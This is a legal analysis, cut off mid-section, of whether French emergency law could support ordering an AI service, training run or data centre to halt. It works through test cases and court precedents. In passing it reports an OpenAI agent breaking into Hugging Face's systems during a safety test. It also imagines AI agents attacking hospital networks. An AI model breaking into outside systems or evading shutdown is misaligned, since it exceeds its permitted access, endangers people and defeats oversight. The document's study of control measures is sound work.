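# Halting AI under French emergency law: the state of emergency, the health emergency and Article 16

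## French emergency powers and the kinds of AI halt they might have to support

Several regimes in French law expand the executive's powers in a crisis. Parliament created the state of emergency (*état d'urgence*) by a law of 3 April 1955, during the Algerian war, and governments have since declared it after riots and terrorist attacks. Parliament added a health emergency (*état d'urgence sanitaire*) in March 2020 in response to the Covid-19 epidemic, and a "state of national security alert" in the Defence Code in August 2026. Article 16 of the 1958 Constitution also lets the President take exceptional measures in a grave institutional crisis. Finally, administrative judges developed the doctrine of exceptional circumstances during the First World War for officials who had to exceed their normal powers.

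None of these regimes was written for artificial intelligence, but a government that wanted to stop an AI system within hours would probably use one of them. An AI halt is a binding state order to temporarily stop an AI service, a training run, or the computers running a model. The AI operator is the company or body that runs the model or the data centre and therefore receives the order.

### Who decides, and on what authority

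The President of the Republic (Emmanuel Macron in 2026) chairs the Council of Ministers, the regular meeting of the government, and signs its decrees. The Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, directs the government and issues most other national regulations. Ministers hold some emergency powers in their own name. A prefect represents the state in each department, the main unit of local administration, and takes many emergency measures there. Parliament, made up of the Assemblée nationale and the Sénat, passes statutes. Except under Article 16, only a statute can extend a declared emergency past its first deadline.

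Challenges to an order go to the administrative courts, headed by the Conseil d'État. An urgent applications judge (*juge des référés*) can suspend a measure within days or hours. The Conseil d'État also advises the government on draft laws. In 2026 it commented on the security alert in its opinion on the defence bill that became the August law, and it may one day have to judge an order made under that alert. The Conseil constitutionnel reviews whether statutes comply with the Constitution. Between March 2017 and January 2018 it struck down provisions of the 1955 law four times.

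An official who orders a company to switch off its machines interferes with its freedom to do business and its use of its property. If the machines answer questions from the public, the order also affects users' freedom to receive information. Article 34 of the Constitution requires the rules on the fundamental guarantees of public liberties to be set by statute. In January 1985, in a case about New Caledonia, the Conseil constitutionnel applied that article to emergencies and held that the legislature is responsible for reconciling freedom with the public order needed to exercise it. So a minister who wants an AI halt normally first looks for a statute that allows it.

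The Prime Minister, prefects and mayors hold a general police power, which lets them take necessary and proportionate measures to protect public order even when no legal text names the specific measure. This power is better suited to closing a street or banning a meeting than to shutting down a service with millions of users. The emergency regimes are therefore relevant, because they either add to the list of permitted measures or relax the requirement that measures be listed.

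| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | First time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of emergency (1955) | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or events amounting to a public calamity | Council of Ministers, by decree | 12 days, then a statute |
| Health emergency (2020) | Health disaster that endangers the population | Council of Ministers, by decree | One month, then a statute |
| Article 16 | Grave and immediate threat to the institutions, the nation's independence, its territory or its international commitments, together with an interruption in the regular working of the constitutional authorities | President, after consulting the Prime Minister, the presidents of both chambers and the Conseil constitutionnel | None |
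| Exceptional circumstances | A situation in which the authority cannot act within the normal rules | The authority that acts, subject to later review by a judge | None fixed |
| Security alert (2026) | Grave and current threat to national security, or one that justifies carrying out defence commitments or deploying forces at short notice | Council of Ministers, by decree | Two months, then a statute |

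The first row follows the *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955), in Légifrance's version, and the last follows Article 35 of *Loi n°2026-791* (2026). Article 16 has no maximum duration, but according to Vie-publique.fr's *Les pouvoirs exceptionnels définis par l'article 16 de la Constitution*, members of Parliament can ask the Conseil constitutionnel after 30 days whether the conditions still hold, and after 60 days the Conseil examines the question on its own initiative. The health emergency regime expired in July 2022, the date Parliament had set, and a government would need a new statute to revive it. The Constitution also provides for a state of siege, but this is poorly suited to a problem in a data centre because it hands police powers to the army in a foreign war or armed insurrection.

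Declaring a state of emergency under the 1955 law lets the authorities use a set of listed measures, but does not itself stop anything. They can close theatres, bars and meeting places, for example, but there may be no measure that applies to a server. Whether the law can support an AI halt therefore depends largely on what the government is physically trying to stop.

### What a halt has to reach

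Public access is the most visible target. A chatbot answers requests that arrive over the internet from an app, a web page or another company's software. The operator can switch the service off for everyone or only for users who appear to be in France. If it refuses, the state can turn to internet providers, which can stop their customers' devices from finding the service or drop the traffic to it. The French government cut off TikTok in New Caledonia in May 2024. Blocking by internet providers leaves the model running and can miss business software that calls it from a server elsewhere. Users can also often get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

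A more thorough halt would stop the computers themselves. A large model runs on racks of specialised chips in a data centre, and several companies may be able to shut it down. The developer can end the programs, the cloud provider can withdraw the machines, the owner of the building can cut its network link or power, and the electricity network can disconnect the site, though batteries and generators may keep it going for a while. Cutting the network link matters most where the model drives agents, programs that carry out chains of actions on other systems, because it stops them from acting on the outside world even while the chips are still on. But an operator with several sites can move the work, so an order aimed at one building may shift the problem to another, possibly in a different country.

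A training run has no public users, so blocking public access would not stop it. Training adjusts the model over weeks or months on a large number of chips, and the developer or its cloud provider can end the job with a command. The software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume later. The operator therefore loses fairly little progress in a temporary halt, but someone could use the same checkpoint to continue training in another country. To prevent this, an order would have to cover the saved copies as well as the machines. The state would also have to know that the run exists, and officials would depend on the developer or the cloud provider for that information, because from outside the building a training run looks much like any other heavy computing.

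A halt order can do something about a model's weights only before they spread. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. A platform that hosts the file can remove it to prevent new downloads, but nobody can recall the copies people already have. Officials would have to find each copy and seize it or order its deletion, which is hopeless for a popular open model. No emergency regime changes this, because the obstacle is practical.

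### The machines and companies within reach

Generative AI had 33 million unique users in France at the start of 2026, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026), and CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables* reports that nearly half the population uses it regularly. Halting a leading service would affect a large part of the public, and a court would weigh that effect.

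Many of those people use American products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The developers are based in the United States and control the models from there, but a foreign company can serve French users from a data centre in Europe, even one in France. Whether the hardware is abroad therefore has to be checked for each service, and a prefect might find that a foreign operator has machines in the department.

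France also has its own developers, the best known of which is Mistral AI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is wary of new controls. In franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic call for regulation to keep competitors from catching up. A French AI company told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that its business ranges from operating its own clusters and servers to building applications for customers. This arrangement makes a halt easier, because the same company controls both the model and the machines.

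The CNRS, the national research centre, operates the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, on which an international group of researchers trained the open model BLOOM in 2022. The state would hardly need emergency law to stop a job on a public machine, or to restrict its own use of AI. In June 2026, as Imperatrice reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026), the government barred its staff from tools such as ChatGPT and imposed a French model, as any employer could. Private sites are the harder case, and their number is likely to grow. In February 2025 Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned investment in AI in France, much of it for data centres, though that figure doesn't show how many chips are running today.

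### Why the question arose in 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. franceinfo's *Anthropic suspend son IA la plus puissante, sous contrainte du gouvernement américain* (2026) reports that the US government had invoked national security and ordered the company to cut access, and that the company could not comply without suspending both models. The order concerned access by "any foreign national", according to Boursorama's *Guerre de l'IA", "souveraineté* (2026), which also describes contenders for the French presidency warning of an "AI war" and calling for independence. This episode is the nearest thing to a real AI halt, and it worked because the operator was within the jurisdiction of the government that gave the order. Although the order concerned only foreign nationals, all users lost access, and a French order limited to users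 in France could meet the same technical difficulty.

The following month, during a safety test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download models. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system it judged dangerous (Loupia, 2026, *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*). The French emergency regimes contain no express power of this kind. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators restrict or withdraw systems and models, but through a regulatory procedure not designed for the first hours of a crisis.

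The French executive has been thinking about the danger. Macron devoted an entire defence council, the restricted meeting at which the President settles security policy, to AI on 14 October 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, contrasted this with the slow progress of the cybersecurity bill on which companies' new security duties depended. The Assemblée nationale had still not debated the bill in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline. On 19 November the Prime Minister, Lecornu, presented a cybersecurity plan. In remarks in info.gouv.fr's *Cybersécurité : l’État renforce la protection des Français* (2026), he described AI as speeding up and multiplying attacks. He also attributed a recent attack on refrigeration plants to Iran, but did not say that AI agents had carried it out.

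No known French official report, parliamentary text or scholarly article applies emergency law to an AI halt, though some works come close. The expert commission on generative AI, which reported to the presidency in November 2026, recommended an interministerial protocol that the state could activate very quickly, but intended it for disinformation. In April 2026 Hugues Moutouh, a prefect and secretary general of the Interior Ministry, proposed an "augmented" state of emergency in Le Grand Continent's *Le régime d'exception dans la crise majeure* (2026). Moutouh defined a major crisis by its intensity and systemic effects, whether its origin is climatic, medical, technological or security-related, and argued that existing instruments are inadequate for such a crisis. The proposal is personal and does not represent the ministry's position.

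souveraine.tech's *L'État hors la loi*, an essay on digital breakdowns, goes through Article 16, requisition and exceptional circumstances one after another. It deals with the reverse problem, a state that has lost its computers and wants to keep working, and it rejects the idea of a "digital state of emergency". One of its points carries over all the same. Exceptional circumstances serve mainly to justify an act afterwards, before a judge, and they give little guidance to the official who has to decide at three in the morning. Whether any of the regimes could support an AI halt is therefore a matter of inference, from texts and judgments that concern other crises.

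### Three test cases

Three situations make that inference easier to test, because each strains the law at a different point.

In Case A, agents running from a data centre in France are disrupting hospitals and communications networks. Few would dispute that this is an emergency, and the building, its power supply and its managers are all within a prefect's jurisdiction. The difficulty is finding a legal measure that covers the computers and applying it before the operator's other sites take over the work.

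In Case B, a service hosted abroad is causing harm in France. A French minister can write to the operator but may lack the practical means to compel it that Washington had in June. The minister could still act through access providers in France to block the public's access to the service. Such an order would impose duties on companies that have done nothing wrong and cut off all the users who were doing no harm.

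In Case C, experts judge a training run in France to be dangerous, but no harm has occurred. This may be the easiest of the three cases to stop physically, since the machines are in France and no member of the public depends on them. Stopping it is harder to justify legally, because the 1955 text requires an imminent danger or a calamity and the 2026 text requires a current threat, while the government has only a forecast that other experts may contest. If the government waits for firmer evidence, the run may finish, and the weights can then leave the country as a file.

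## Declaring a state of emergency under the 1955 law

France has applied the state of emergency nine times since 1955, always in response to unrest, revolt or terrorism. The interior minister and prefects can use the powers in the 1955 law only after a declaration. A government considering using them to halt AI would therefore have to determine whether the situation meets the law's conditions before looking for a suitable measure.

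### From the decree to the end of the emergency

In 1955 only Parliament could declare a state of emergency. Charles de Gaulle gave this power to the Council of Ministers by an ordinance of April 1960, after the "barricades" revolt in Algiers. The President now signs the decree once the Council has discussed it.

The decree can be very short. *Décret n° 2005-1386 du 8 novembre 2005* (Journal officiel, 2005), which Jacques Chirac signed during the 2005 riots, cites the 1955 law and "urgency" and declares a state of emergency in metropolitan France from midnight. It also gives the authorities the power to search premises, which the law grants only if the decree or an extension statute expressly includes it. It doesn't describe the riots or specify which of the law's two grounds applies. A decree aimed at an AI system could be just as brief, leaving the technical evidence for any later court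 case.

The government sets the territory of a state of emergency in two steps. Under article 2, in Légifrance's consolidated text, the declaring decree names the areas where the emergency is in force, and a second decree names the zones within them where it will apply. The second decree doesn't need to go through the Council of Ministers. In 2005 the emergency covered all of metropolitan France, but the second decree confined most of the measures to the main urban areas. A government could in principle declare an emergency only in the department that houses a data centre, but it would have a good reason to cover a larger area, since the operator might move the work to another department.

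Parliament must pass any extension before the first twelve days run out, and the statute must fix the final duration. The 2005 emergency began at the start of 9 November and would have expired at the end of 20 November, according to Houillon (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, the report on the bill to extend it. In New Caledonia in 1985, the extension came a few hours late, so Parliament had to re-establish the state of emergency. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld that law, ruling that Parliament could provide for a state of emergency even though the Constitution mentions the state of siege but not the state of emergency.

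From the first day of the state of emergency, the government must also inform both chambers of Parliament without delay of the measures it takes, and the authorities must send them a copy of every act adopted under the law. Both chambers can ask for more information. Members of Parliament would therefore learn of an order to an AI operator almost at once, even if the government preferred to keep it quiet.

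Articles 1 to 4-1 contain no procedure for ending an extended emergency early. Parliament has put one in the extension statutes instead. The 2005 statute extended the emergency for three months but let the Council of Ministers end it sooner by decree, and Chirac used that power in January 2006.

An extension can also lapse unintentionally, because under article 4 the extension statute ceases to have effect fifteen clear days after the government resigns or the President dissolves the Assemblée nationale. A dissolution ended the emergency in 1955 and again in 1962. The next lapse could follow the presidential election in spring 2027, after which the government customarily resigns. An emergency extended over the preceding winter would lapse about two weeks after the resignation unless Parliament provided otherwise, as it did in December 2016 ahead of the 2017 elections.

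### The two triggers

Article 1 allows a declaration either when there is an imminent danger "resulting from serious breaches of public order" (the public-order trigger) or when events occur that, by their nature and gravity, amount to a public calamity (the calamity trigger).

The law's public-order trigger came out of the Algerian war. Edgar Faure's government wanted exceptional police powers in Algeria, but a state of siege required a foreign war or an armed insurrection, and officially Algeria was only suffering "troubles". Faure later admitted that the state of emergency differed little from the state of siege, and that the government had avoided the word "siege" because it made people think of war. Opponents objected that the bill's conditions were vague. The interior minister told deputies that the disorders themselves were less serious than the prospect that they would continue with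 no way out, according to Robert Carvais's chapter in *L'état d'urgence* (2017), edited by Halpérin, Hennette-Vauchez and Millard. Carvais concludes that the government was trying to prevent a risk whose size it didn't know. The Assemblée passed the bill by 379 votes to 219 after ten hours of debate.

Some people linked the calamity trigger to the September 1954 earthquake in Orléansville, Algeria, a link Carvais calls a political decoy. In the same book, Patricia Rrapi argues that the government included calamities to make a law aimed at the Algerian uprising look more objective. There is little evidence that anyone in 1955 was planning for disasters, and the law's powers, such as curfews and house arrest, are those police would use against rebels.

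No government appears ever to have used the calamity trigger, alone or together with the other trigger. Rrapi found no case up to 2017. A 2016 Senate report states both that it had never been used and that it had been used only locally, but the overseas declarations all followed unrest. Later governments have had obvious occasions to use it. In March 2020, however, Parliament created a separate regime for the epidemic, and when Cyclone Chido devastated Mayotte in December 2024, the government declared a "state of exceptional natural calamity" under a different law.

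| In force | Territory | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 1955 | Algeria | Independence uprising |
| May to June 1958 | Metropolitan France | Revolt in Algiers on 13 May |
| April 1961 to October 1962 | Metropolitan France | Generals' putsch in Algiers |
| January to June 1985 | New Caledonia | Violence over independence |
| October 1986, very briefly | Wallis and Futuna | Local unrest |
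| October to November 1987 | Windward Islands, French Polynesia | Riots in Papeete |
| 9 November 2005 to 4 January 2006 | Metropolitan France | Riots in the suburbs |
| 14 November 2015 to 1 November 2017 | Metropolitan France, soon extended to overseas departments | Terrorist attacks in Paris |
| 15 to 27 May 2024 (Paris time) | New Caledonia | Riots over a change to voting rights |

Houillon and Halpérin and colleagues differ by about two weeks on when the emergencies of 1955 and 1958 ended.

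The calamity trigger has never been used, but politicians have discussed what it means. Houillon's report lists fires, floods, burst dams, landslides, oil spills and epidemics. In February 2016, during the debate on a bill to write the state of emergency into the Constitution, the justice minister, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, told deputies that a calamity could include an extremely serious event in which human activity had played a part, such as a nuclear accident. Delphine Batho, a deputy, argued that replacing the word "events" with "major damage" would prevent the government from declaring an emergency when a nuclear accident had not yet happened but decisions were already necessary.

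The Senate removed calamities from the bill. Its law committee thought the notion too easy to stretch and the doctrine of exceptional circumstances better suited to disasters. It added that if looting followed a disaster, the government could still rely on the public-order trigger. The bill failed, leaving the 1955 wording in place, so these exchanges show how politicians read the phrase but don't bind a judge.

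### How closely the Conseil d'État reviews a declaration

An AI operator could challenge the declaration itself as well as the order it received, but the precedents are discouraging. On 14 November 2005 the urgent applications judge of the Conseil d'État rejected a request by Frédéric Rolin, a law professor, to suspend the decree declaring a state of emergency. The judge held that the President has broad discretion over whether and where to declare an emergency, subject to some judicial review. Given that the violence had worsened since 27 October and spread across much of the country, the judge saw no serious doubt that the declaration was lawful.

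By December the riots had largely stopped, and a group of legal academics asked the judge to order the President to end the emergency. On 9 December the judge accepted that circumstances had changed considerably, but he let the emergency continue, partly because violence might flare up again during the end-of-year celebrations. The risk of new violence was therefore enough to keep an emergency in force, at least a few weeks after actual riots.

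The full judicial assembly of the Conseil d'État decided Rolin's main case on 24 March 2006. It held that Parliament had ratified the declaration by extending it, and that nobody could contest the decree's legality in court any longer. An operator can therefore challenge the declaration during the first twelve days, but once an extension statute is in force, it has to challenge the individual order instead, or a refusal to end the emergency early.

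The Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights association, tried the second of these in January 2016. On 27 January, the urgent applications judge ruled that he could not suspend the state of emergency, because Parliament had extended it, but that he could review the President's refusal to end it. He again recognised that the President had wide discretion. He found that the danger that had justified the emergency remained, citing further attacks in France and abroad, foiled plots and France's military operations.

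In these cases the judges checked that the decision rested on real facts and that the President could reasonably reach his conclusion from them. They didn't ask whether they would have declared an emergency themselves. A declaration over an AI system would probably get the same deference, but the facts would be harder to establish. Everyone could see the burnt cars in 2005, whereas a judge would need experts to explain what an AI agent had done, and the operator would have its own experts.

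### The refusal of October 2026

The political threshold can be higher than the legal one. On 17 October 2026, looting and fires in Paris, Lyon, Marseille and several other cities followed a protest against the cost of living. The next day Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister and the presidential candidate of Les Républicains, called on Macron to convene the Council of Ministers and declare a state of emergency, as in 2005. He argued that ordinary means were no longer enough.

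The government chose curfews instead. On 19 October Lecornu asked prefects to impose them in limited areas. LCP's *Violences urbaines* (2026) quotes him calling the state of emergency "something heavy", including to set up, but he kept it as an option in case it became necessary. RTL's *Paris à 23h, Nice et Lyon dès 21h, mineurs ciblés* (2026) reports that prefects or mayors imposed the curfews, which began at different hours in different cities and in several places applied only to minors. Two days after Lecornu's request, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, told the Senate that France was "not at a stage" where the government would declare an emergency. According to Public Sénat's *Violences urbaines* (2026), he intended to use ordinary police measures for the protests planned for 24 October.

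A declaration might not have been lawful either. Couronne (2026), in *Violences urbaines*, considered one possible but its legality unsettled, and pointed out that the authorities could already impose curfews without it. Article 1 doesn't require the government to exhaust its ordinary powers first, but governments have often acted as if it did. In 2005 the riots went on for twelve nights before the declaration, and mayors had already tried curfews. The violence had peaked on the night of 6 to 7 November, when rioters burned 1,408 cars, and was starting to decline when the emergency began. After the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, by contrast, the government declared an emergency the same night.

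An AI crisis might lead the government to declare a state of emergency, as in 2015, rather than refuse one, as in 2026. Lecornu could refuse because curfews were a milder way to address the same problem. A prefect has no such milder measure for a data centre whose agents are attacking hospitals. But the government would also consider what a declaration would add, and if the 1955 law contained no measure that applied to the machines, speed would be a poor reason to declare an emergency.

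### Applying the triggers to the three cases

In Case A, where agents running in France disrupt hospitals and communications, the public-order trigger fits fairly well. Public order in French law includes public safety and public health, and Houillon's definition also covers whatever public services need to function. The breaches have begun, and more will follow if the agents keep running. Article 1 does not require street unrest, although every declaration so far has followed violence by people. An operator could argue that a computer failure, however serious, is a technical incident for ordinary law, but that argument would weaken quickly once patients were in danger.

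The calamity trigger is also available in Case A if the damage is large enough. Urvoas's nuclear example suggests that a man-made technological disaster can qualify, and widespread hospital failures would have comparable effects. The government would still be asking a court to accept the first use of this trigger in more than seventy years. Since the decree doesn't have to name a trigger, the government could sensibly defend it on both grounds, putting the public-order argument first.

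In Case B, where the service runs abroad, the location of the computers matters less for declaring the emergency than it will later. Article 1 concerns danger in the territory where the emergency applies, and it doesn't require the cause to be there. It is harder to show that the harm is of a kind the article covers. A foreign service that helps people organise arson, or attacks French networks, could cause serious breaches of public order. One that spreads false medical advice or defrauds its users may do great damage without causing such breaches, and the damage would be a public calamity only on an extreme scale. The New Caledonian emergency of 2024 is a limited precedent, because the riots justified the declaration and the government's block on TikTok was an additional measure.

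Case C is the hardest, because the government has only a disputed forecast of what the training run will produce.

The best argument for including it is that the law's purpose is preventive. An imminent danger is by definition one that has not yet caused its full harm, and article 5 gives prefects their powers to prevent disturbances. The interior minister of 1955 defended the law as a way to stop a situation from getting worse, and in December 2005 the judge accepted a prediction about New Year's Eve. If the finished model could carry out serious attacks and its weights could leave the country within minutes, waiting for the first attack would defeat that purpose. Batho's remarks about a nuclear accident that had not yet happened support the same approach under the calamity trigger.

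The word "resulting" is an obstacle to this reading, because the danger must result from serious breaches of public order and Case C involves none. The judges of 2005 and 2016 did rely on predictions, but they were predicting the return of violence that had already occurred. Batho was also discussing a different trigger and a bill that never passed. Moreover, physical readings can show that a reactor is about to fail, but no such readings support a disputed forecast about a model. If the words covered any serious predicted danger, the executive could restrict liberties throughout the country on the strength of expert opinion, so courts have good reason to interpret a law of this kind narrowly.

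The objection is stronger, and a declaration based on the forecast alone would probably be unlawful. That could change if the unfinished model broke into outside systems during a test, as the OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The government could then point to an actual breach and argue that something worse was imminent. It would still have to show that the breach was serious enough to threaten public order, and that the danger came from the continuing run rather than from a mistake the developer had already corrected.

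## What the 1955 law lets the authorities do to an AI operator

The 1955 law gives the interior minister and the prefects a closed list of measures. Most of them concern people, gatherings and weapons, and Parliament began adding measures on computer data and websites only in 2015. An official who wants to stop an AI system has to find a measure on the list that applies to the machines, or put pressure on the people who run them.

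The site must also be in a zone named by the second decree before the authorities can search or close it. House arrest is limited to the same zones, but movement bans, weapons orders and requisitions are available wherever the emergency is in force. In November 2015 the zones at first covered only the Paris region. Philippe Bas, who reported on the extension bill for the Senate's law committee, noted that a further decree widened them to all of metropolitan France a day later. If an AI operator moved its work from Paris to Marseille, the government could widen the zones just as quickly.

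### Restricting staff and dissolving groups

Article 5 lets a prefect ban people or vehicles from moving in certain places at certain times, in order to prevent disturbances. In Case A, where agents in a French data centre are disrupting hospitals, the prefect could keep staff off the site at night and stop lorries from delivering fuel for its generators. The servers would keep running, because technicians can manage them remotely and the site needs its generators only if it loses mains power. The prefect must also take account of people's family and working lives, so a long ban on reaching a workplace would be hard to defend.

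The prefect can also ban a named person from all or part of the department for a limited time. The prefect must have serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour threatens security and public order, and the ban can't cover the person's home. Bas observed that removing a dangerous individual from one department moves the problem to another. A ban may have no effect on a software engineer's work, since the engineer can log in from anywhere.

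Article 5 once contained a measure better suited to industrial sites, which let prefects create "protection or security zones" and regulate who stayed in them. They created at least 59 between November 2015 and November 2017, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2017-684 QPC du 11 janvier 2018* (2018). Most protected events such as the Euro 2016 football tournament, but some covered barracks, ports and plants handling dangerous substances. A zone around a data centre would have been consistent with these uses.

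In January 2018, however, the Conseil constitutionnel struck the power down for infringing freedom of movement. Its decision concerned the wording in force before July 2017, but the current text on Légifrance shows the power as repealed. A law of October 2017 had already put similar "protection perimeters" into ordinary law. Castex and Darmanin, as Prime Minister and interior minister, later described these perimeters as a tool for preventing terrorism. Both kinds of zone let the authorities control who enters a site, but not the computers inside it.

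Under article 6, only the interior minister can order house arrest. The person must live in an emergency zone, and there must be serious reasons to think that their behaviour is a threat. The minister can confine the person to a dwelling for up to twelve hours a day, require up to three visits a day to the police, and take away their passport. House arrest can't exceed twelve months in total during one emergency unless the minister extends it, by up to three months at a time.

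An executive who refuses to stop agents that are disabling hospitals might well meet article 6's condition for house arrest. But the minister couldn't use article 6 to order the executive to switch anything off, and the article doesn't mention internet access. It allows a ban on contact with named people, but only if they too are a threat. House arrest could delay a halt if it removed the engineers who know how to shut the system down safely. In Case B, where the service runs abroad, the people in charge probably live abroad too. In Case C, the engineers are carrying out a training run that has harmed no one, and a disputed forecast about the model is weak evidence about their behaviour.

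Article 6-1 lets the Council of Ministers dissolve associations and informal groups that take part in serious breaches of public order, facilitate them or incite them. It could apply to a collective that runs AI agents to attack public services. But most AI operators are commercial companies, which are not associations under French law. Dissolution is also permanent, and it doesn't shut down any servers. Bas saw little point in the provision even for its intended targets, because the government could already dissolve violent groups under ordinary law.

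### Can the authorities close a data centre?

Article 8 looks more promising. It lets the interior minister or the prefect order the provisional closure of performance halls, bars and "*lieux de réunion de toute nature*" (meeting places of any kind). It sets no maximum duration, so a closure can last as long as the emergency.

A government lawyer could argue that the phrase "of any kind" is deliberately broad, that people meet and work in data centres, and that the law exists to prevent disorder. A judge who had just heard evidence about failing hospitals might want to agree.

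The wording weighs against using this power to close a data centre. "Of any kind" expands the category of meeting places, but people don't go to a building full of servers to meet. The others on the list are all places where people gather: halls, bars and, since 2016, places of worship where speakers incite hatred or terrorism. The rest of the article is about banning meetings and marches, and Bas's report described the whole power as the policing of meetings and public places.

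When Parliament extended searches from homes to "any place" in November 2015, it left the closure list unchanged, which suggests that the list's limits are deliberate. Breaching a closure order is also a criminal offence, and French courts interpret criminal provisions strictly. A data centre therefore almost certainly falls outside article 8, although a prefect could close an auditorium or event space on the same site.

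Even a valid closure might not stop the system, because it would only keep people out of the building, and the servers could run for days without them. To stop the servers, the prefect would need the power to cut the electricity or end the programs, which article 8 doesn't provide.

Treating a chatbot or a social network as a virtual meeting place under article 8 is hard to reconcile with article 11, where Parliament dealt with online services separately and allowed their interruption only in connection with terrorism. That restriction would be pointless if any prefect could close a website under article 8.

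### Weapons and requisitions

Under article 9, the authorities can order people to hand over weapons and ammunition in categories A to C of the Internal Security Code. Commercial servers and AI models are not in those categories, even if someone is using them for an attack.

Article 10 is more useful because it lets the state use the Defence Code's requisition powers once an emergency is declared. Under those powers, the state can demand goods or services in return for payment. Bas traced the link to a 1938 law on organising the country in wartime, and noted that it extends to controlling and rationing energy and raw materials. The 1955 law adds no measure of its own here, so an official would have to find the power to give a particular order, and its limits, in the Defence Code.

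### Searches, copies and seized machines

Paragraph I of article 11 lets the minister or the prefect order a search without first asking a judge. This power must be expressly granted, but a single sentence is enough, as in the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Décret no 2015-1475 du 14 novembre 2015* (2015), issued after the Paris attacks.

The police can search a place if there are serious reasons to think that someone whose behaviour is a threat frequents it, except for premises used for parliamentary work or by lawyers, judges and journalists for their profession. This condition is hard to meet for a data centre, because an AI agent is not a person and a criminal who rents servers from another city doesn't frequent the building that houses them. The prefect would have to identify someone who does, such as a manager who knows about the attacks but keeps the agents running.

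The prefect must specify the place and time of the search and inform the public prosecutor. A search between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. requires special justification based on urgency or the needs of the operation. A senior police officer with criminal-investigation powers (*officier de police judiciaire*) must be present, along with either the occupant, their representative or two witnesses. Anyone present whose behaviour appears to be a threat can be held there for up to four hours while the search continues.

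During a search, the police can look at data on the computers there and at data stored elsewhere that those computers can access. A search of a developer's Paris office could reach files in a cloud account. If the police find material about the threat, they can copy the data. They can take the equipment that holds the data only if they can't make or finish a copy during the search.

The next steps limit what the state can do with either:

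1. At the end of the search, the authority asks the urgent applications judge of the local administrative court for permission to use the data. Nobody may open it before then.
2. The judge has 48 hours to decide whether the seizure was lawful, and must exclude anything unrelated to the threat. If the judge refuses permission, the authority destroys the copies and returns the equipment, subject to an appeal.
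3. If the judge agrees, the authority can keep the equipment for up to 15 days and the copied data for up to three months. The judge can extend these periods by the same length if there are technical difficulties.

Parliament added the judge's role in July 2016, after the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down an earlier copying power that lacked such safeguards.

Seizure could stop an AI system in practice. A large model and its checkpoints can take up terabytes, so the police may not be able to finish copying them during a search. The police could then lawfully remove the storage equipment, and the programs that depended on it would fail.

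But this would be a side effect of a power meant for gathering information. If the police only copy the data, the original keeps running. If they seize equipment, they can't keep it merely because switching it back on would be dangerous, and the operator can restart the model on other machines in the meantime. If a prefect ordered a search mainly to disable the servers, a court could annul the order for misuse of power (*détournement de pouvoir*), which means using a power for a purpose other than the one Parliament intended. Removing the servers could also harm customers unconnected to the threat, since cloud providers often store many companies' data on the same equipment.

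A search is more useful for finding out what is happening. In Case A, it could help officials identify which programs are attacking the hospitals and who controls them. In Case C, it could turn up technical records that are better evidence than the disputed forecast. But the prefect would first have to show that someone at the site was a threat, and might need those records to do so.

If the police discover a criminal offence during the search, the officer can seize whatever is useful to the investigation and must inform the prosecutor. Criminal procedure then governs how long the authorities keep the equipment. Case A would probably involve such an offence, because breaking into computer systems is a crime. But prosecutors can investigate that crime without a state of emergency, so this seizure power isn't a reason to declare one.

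### Interrupting an online service

Only paragraph II of article 11 expressly allows the authorities to stop a digital service. It lets the interior minister take any measure to interrupt an online public communication service that incites or glorifies acts of terrorism.

This paragraph of the law replaced a power to censor the press. The original law let the authorities control newspapers, radio, films and plays if the declaring decree or the extension statute expressly allowed it. Officials told Bas that no government had ever used the power, and the government's bill of November 2015 would have abolished it. On 18 November, Mazetier, Fourage and colleagues (2015) proposed *Amendement n° CL41*, which would have kept the power in full. They argued that some coverage of the January 2015 attacks had put the public and the police at risk, but withdrew the amendment.

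The next day the Assemblée adopted a narrower proposal. *Amendement n° 57 (Rect)* (Lagarde, Vigier and colleagues, 2015) was meant to restore press control only for websites and social networks. The Senate committee approved the bill unchanged, with a week left before the emergency expired. Parliament therefore wrote the provision very quickly, with terrorist propaganda in mind.

The minister doesn't appear to need express authorisation in the decree to use paragraph II. In 2024, opponents of the TikTok block in New Caledonia argued that the emergency decrees had not provided for its use (Conseil d'État, 2024). But only paragraph I, which covers searches, requires the decree to authorise its use expressly. Unlike paragraph I, paragraph II also isn't limited to the emergency zones.

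#### Is an AI service covered at all?

The 1955 law doesn't define "online public communication service". France's 2004 law on the digital economy describes online public communication as sending digital data that is not private correspondence, at a person's request, through a system that allows a two-way exchange.

A chatbot open to the public fits most of this definition, because it sends data on request and the exchange goes both ways. The operator could object that each conversation is private correspondence, unlike a post on a social network, but correspondence normally means messages between people, and the operator offers the same service to anyone who signs up. The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 1er avril 2025* (2025), the final judgment on the TikTok block, also linked freedom of expression to people's ability to access online services and express themselves there. A court would probably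 find that the definition covers a public chatbot.

It is less clear whether the law covers a programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. If anyone can open an account, the operator arguably offers a service to the public. A private connection for one hospital or bank is much harder to describe that way. If a customer used the model to run a public chatbot that spread terrorist propaganda, the minister's power to take "any measure" could still support an order to the operator to cut that customer off.

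A training run is not an online public communication service, and neither are agents that break into hospital networks, because neither communicates with the public. However, an operator might run such a service on the same machines.

#### The terrorism condition

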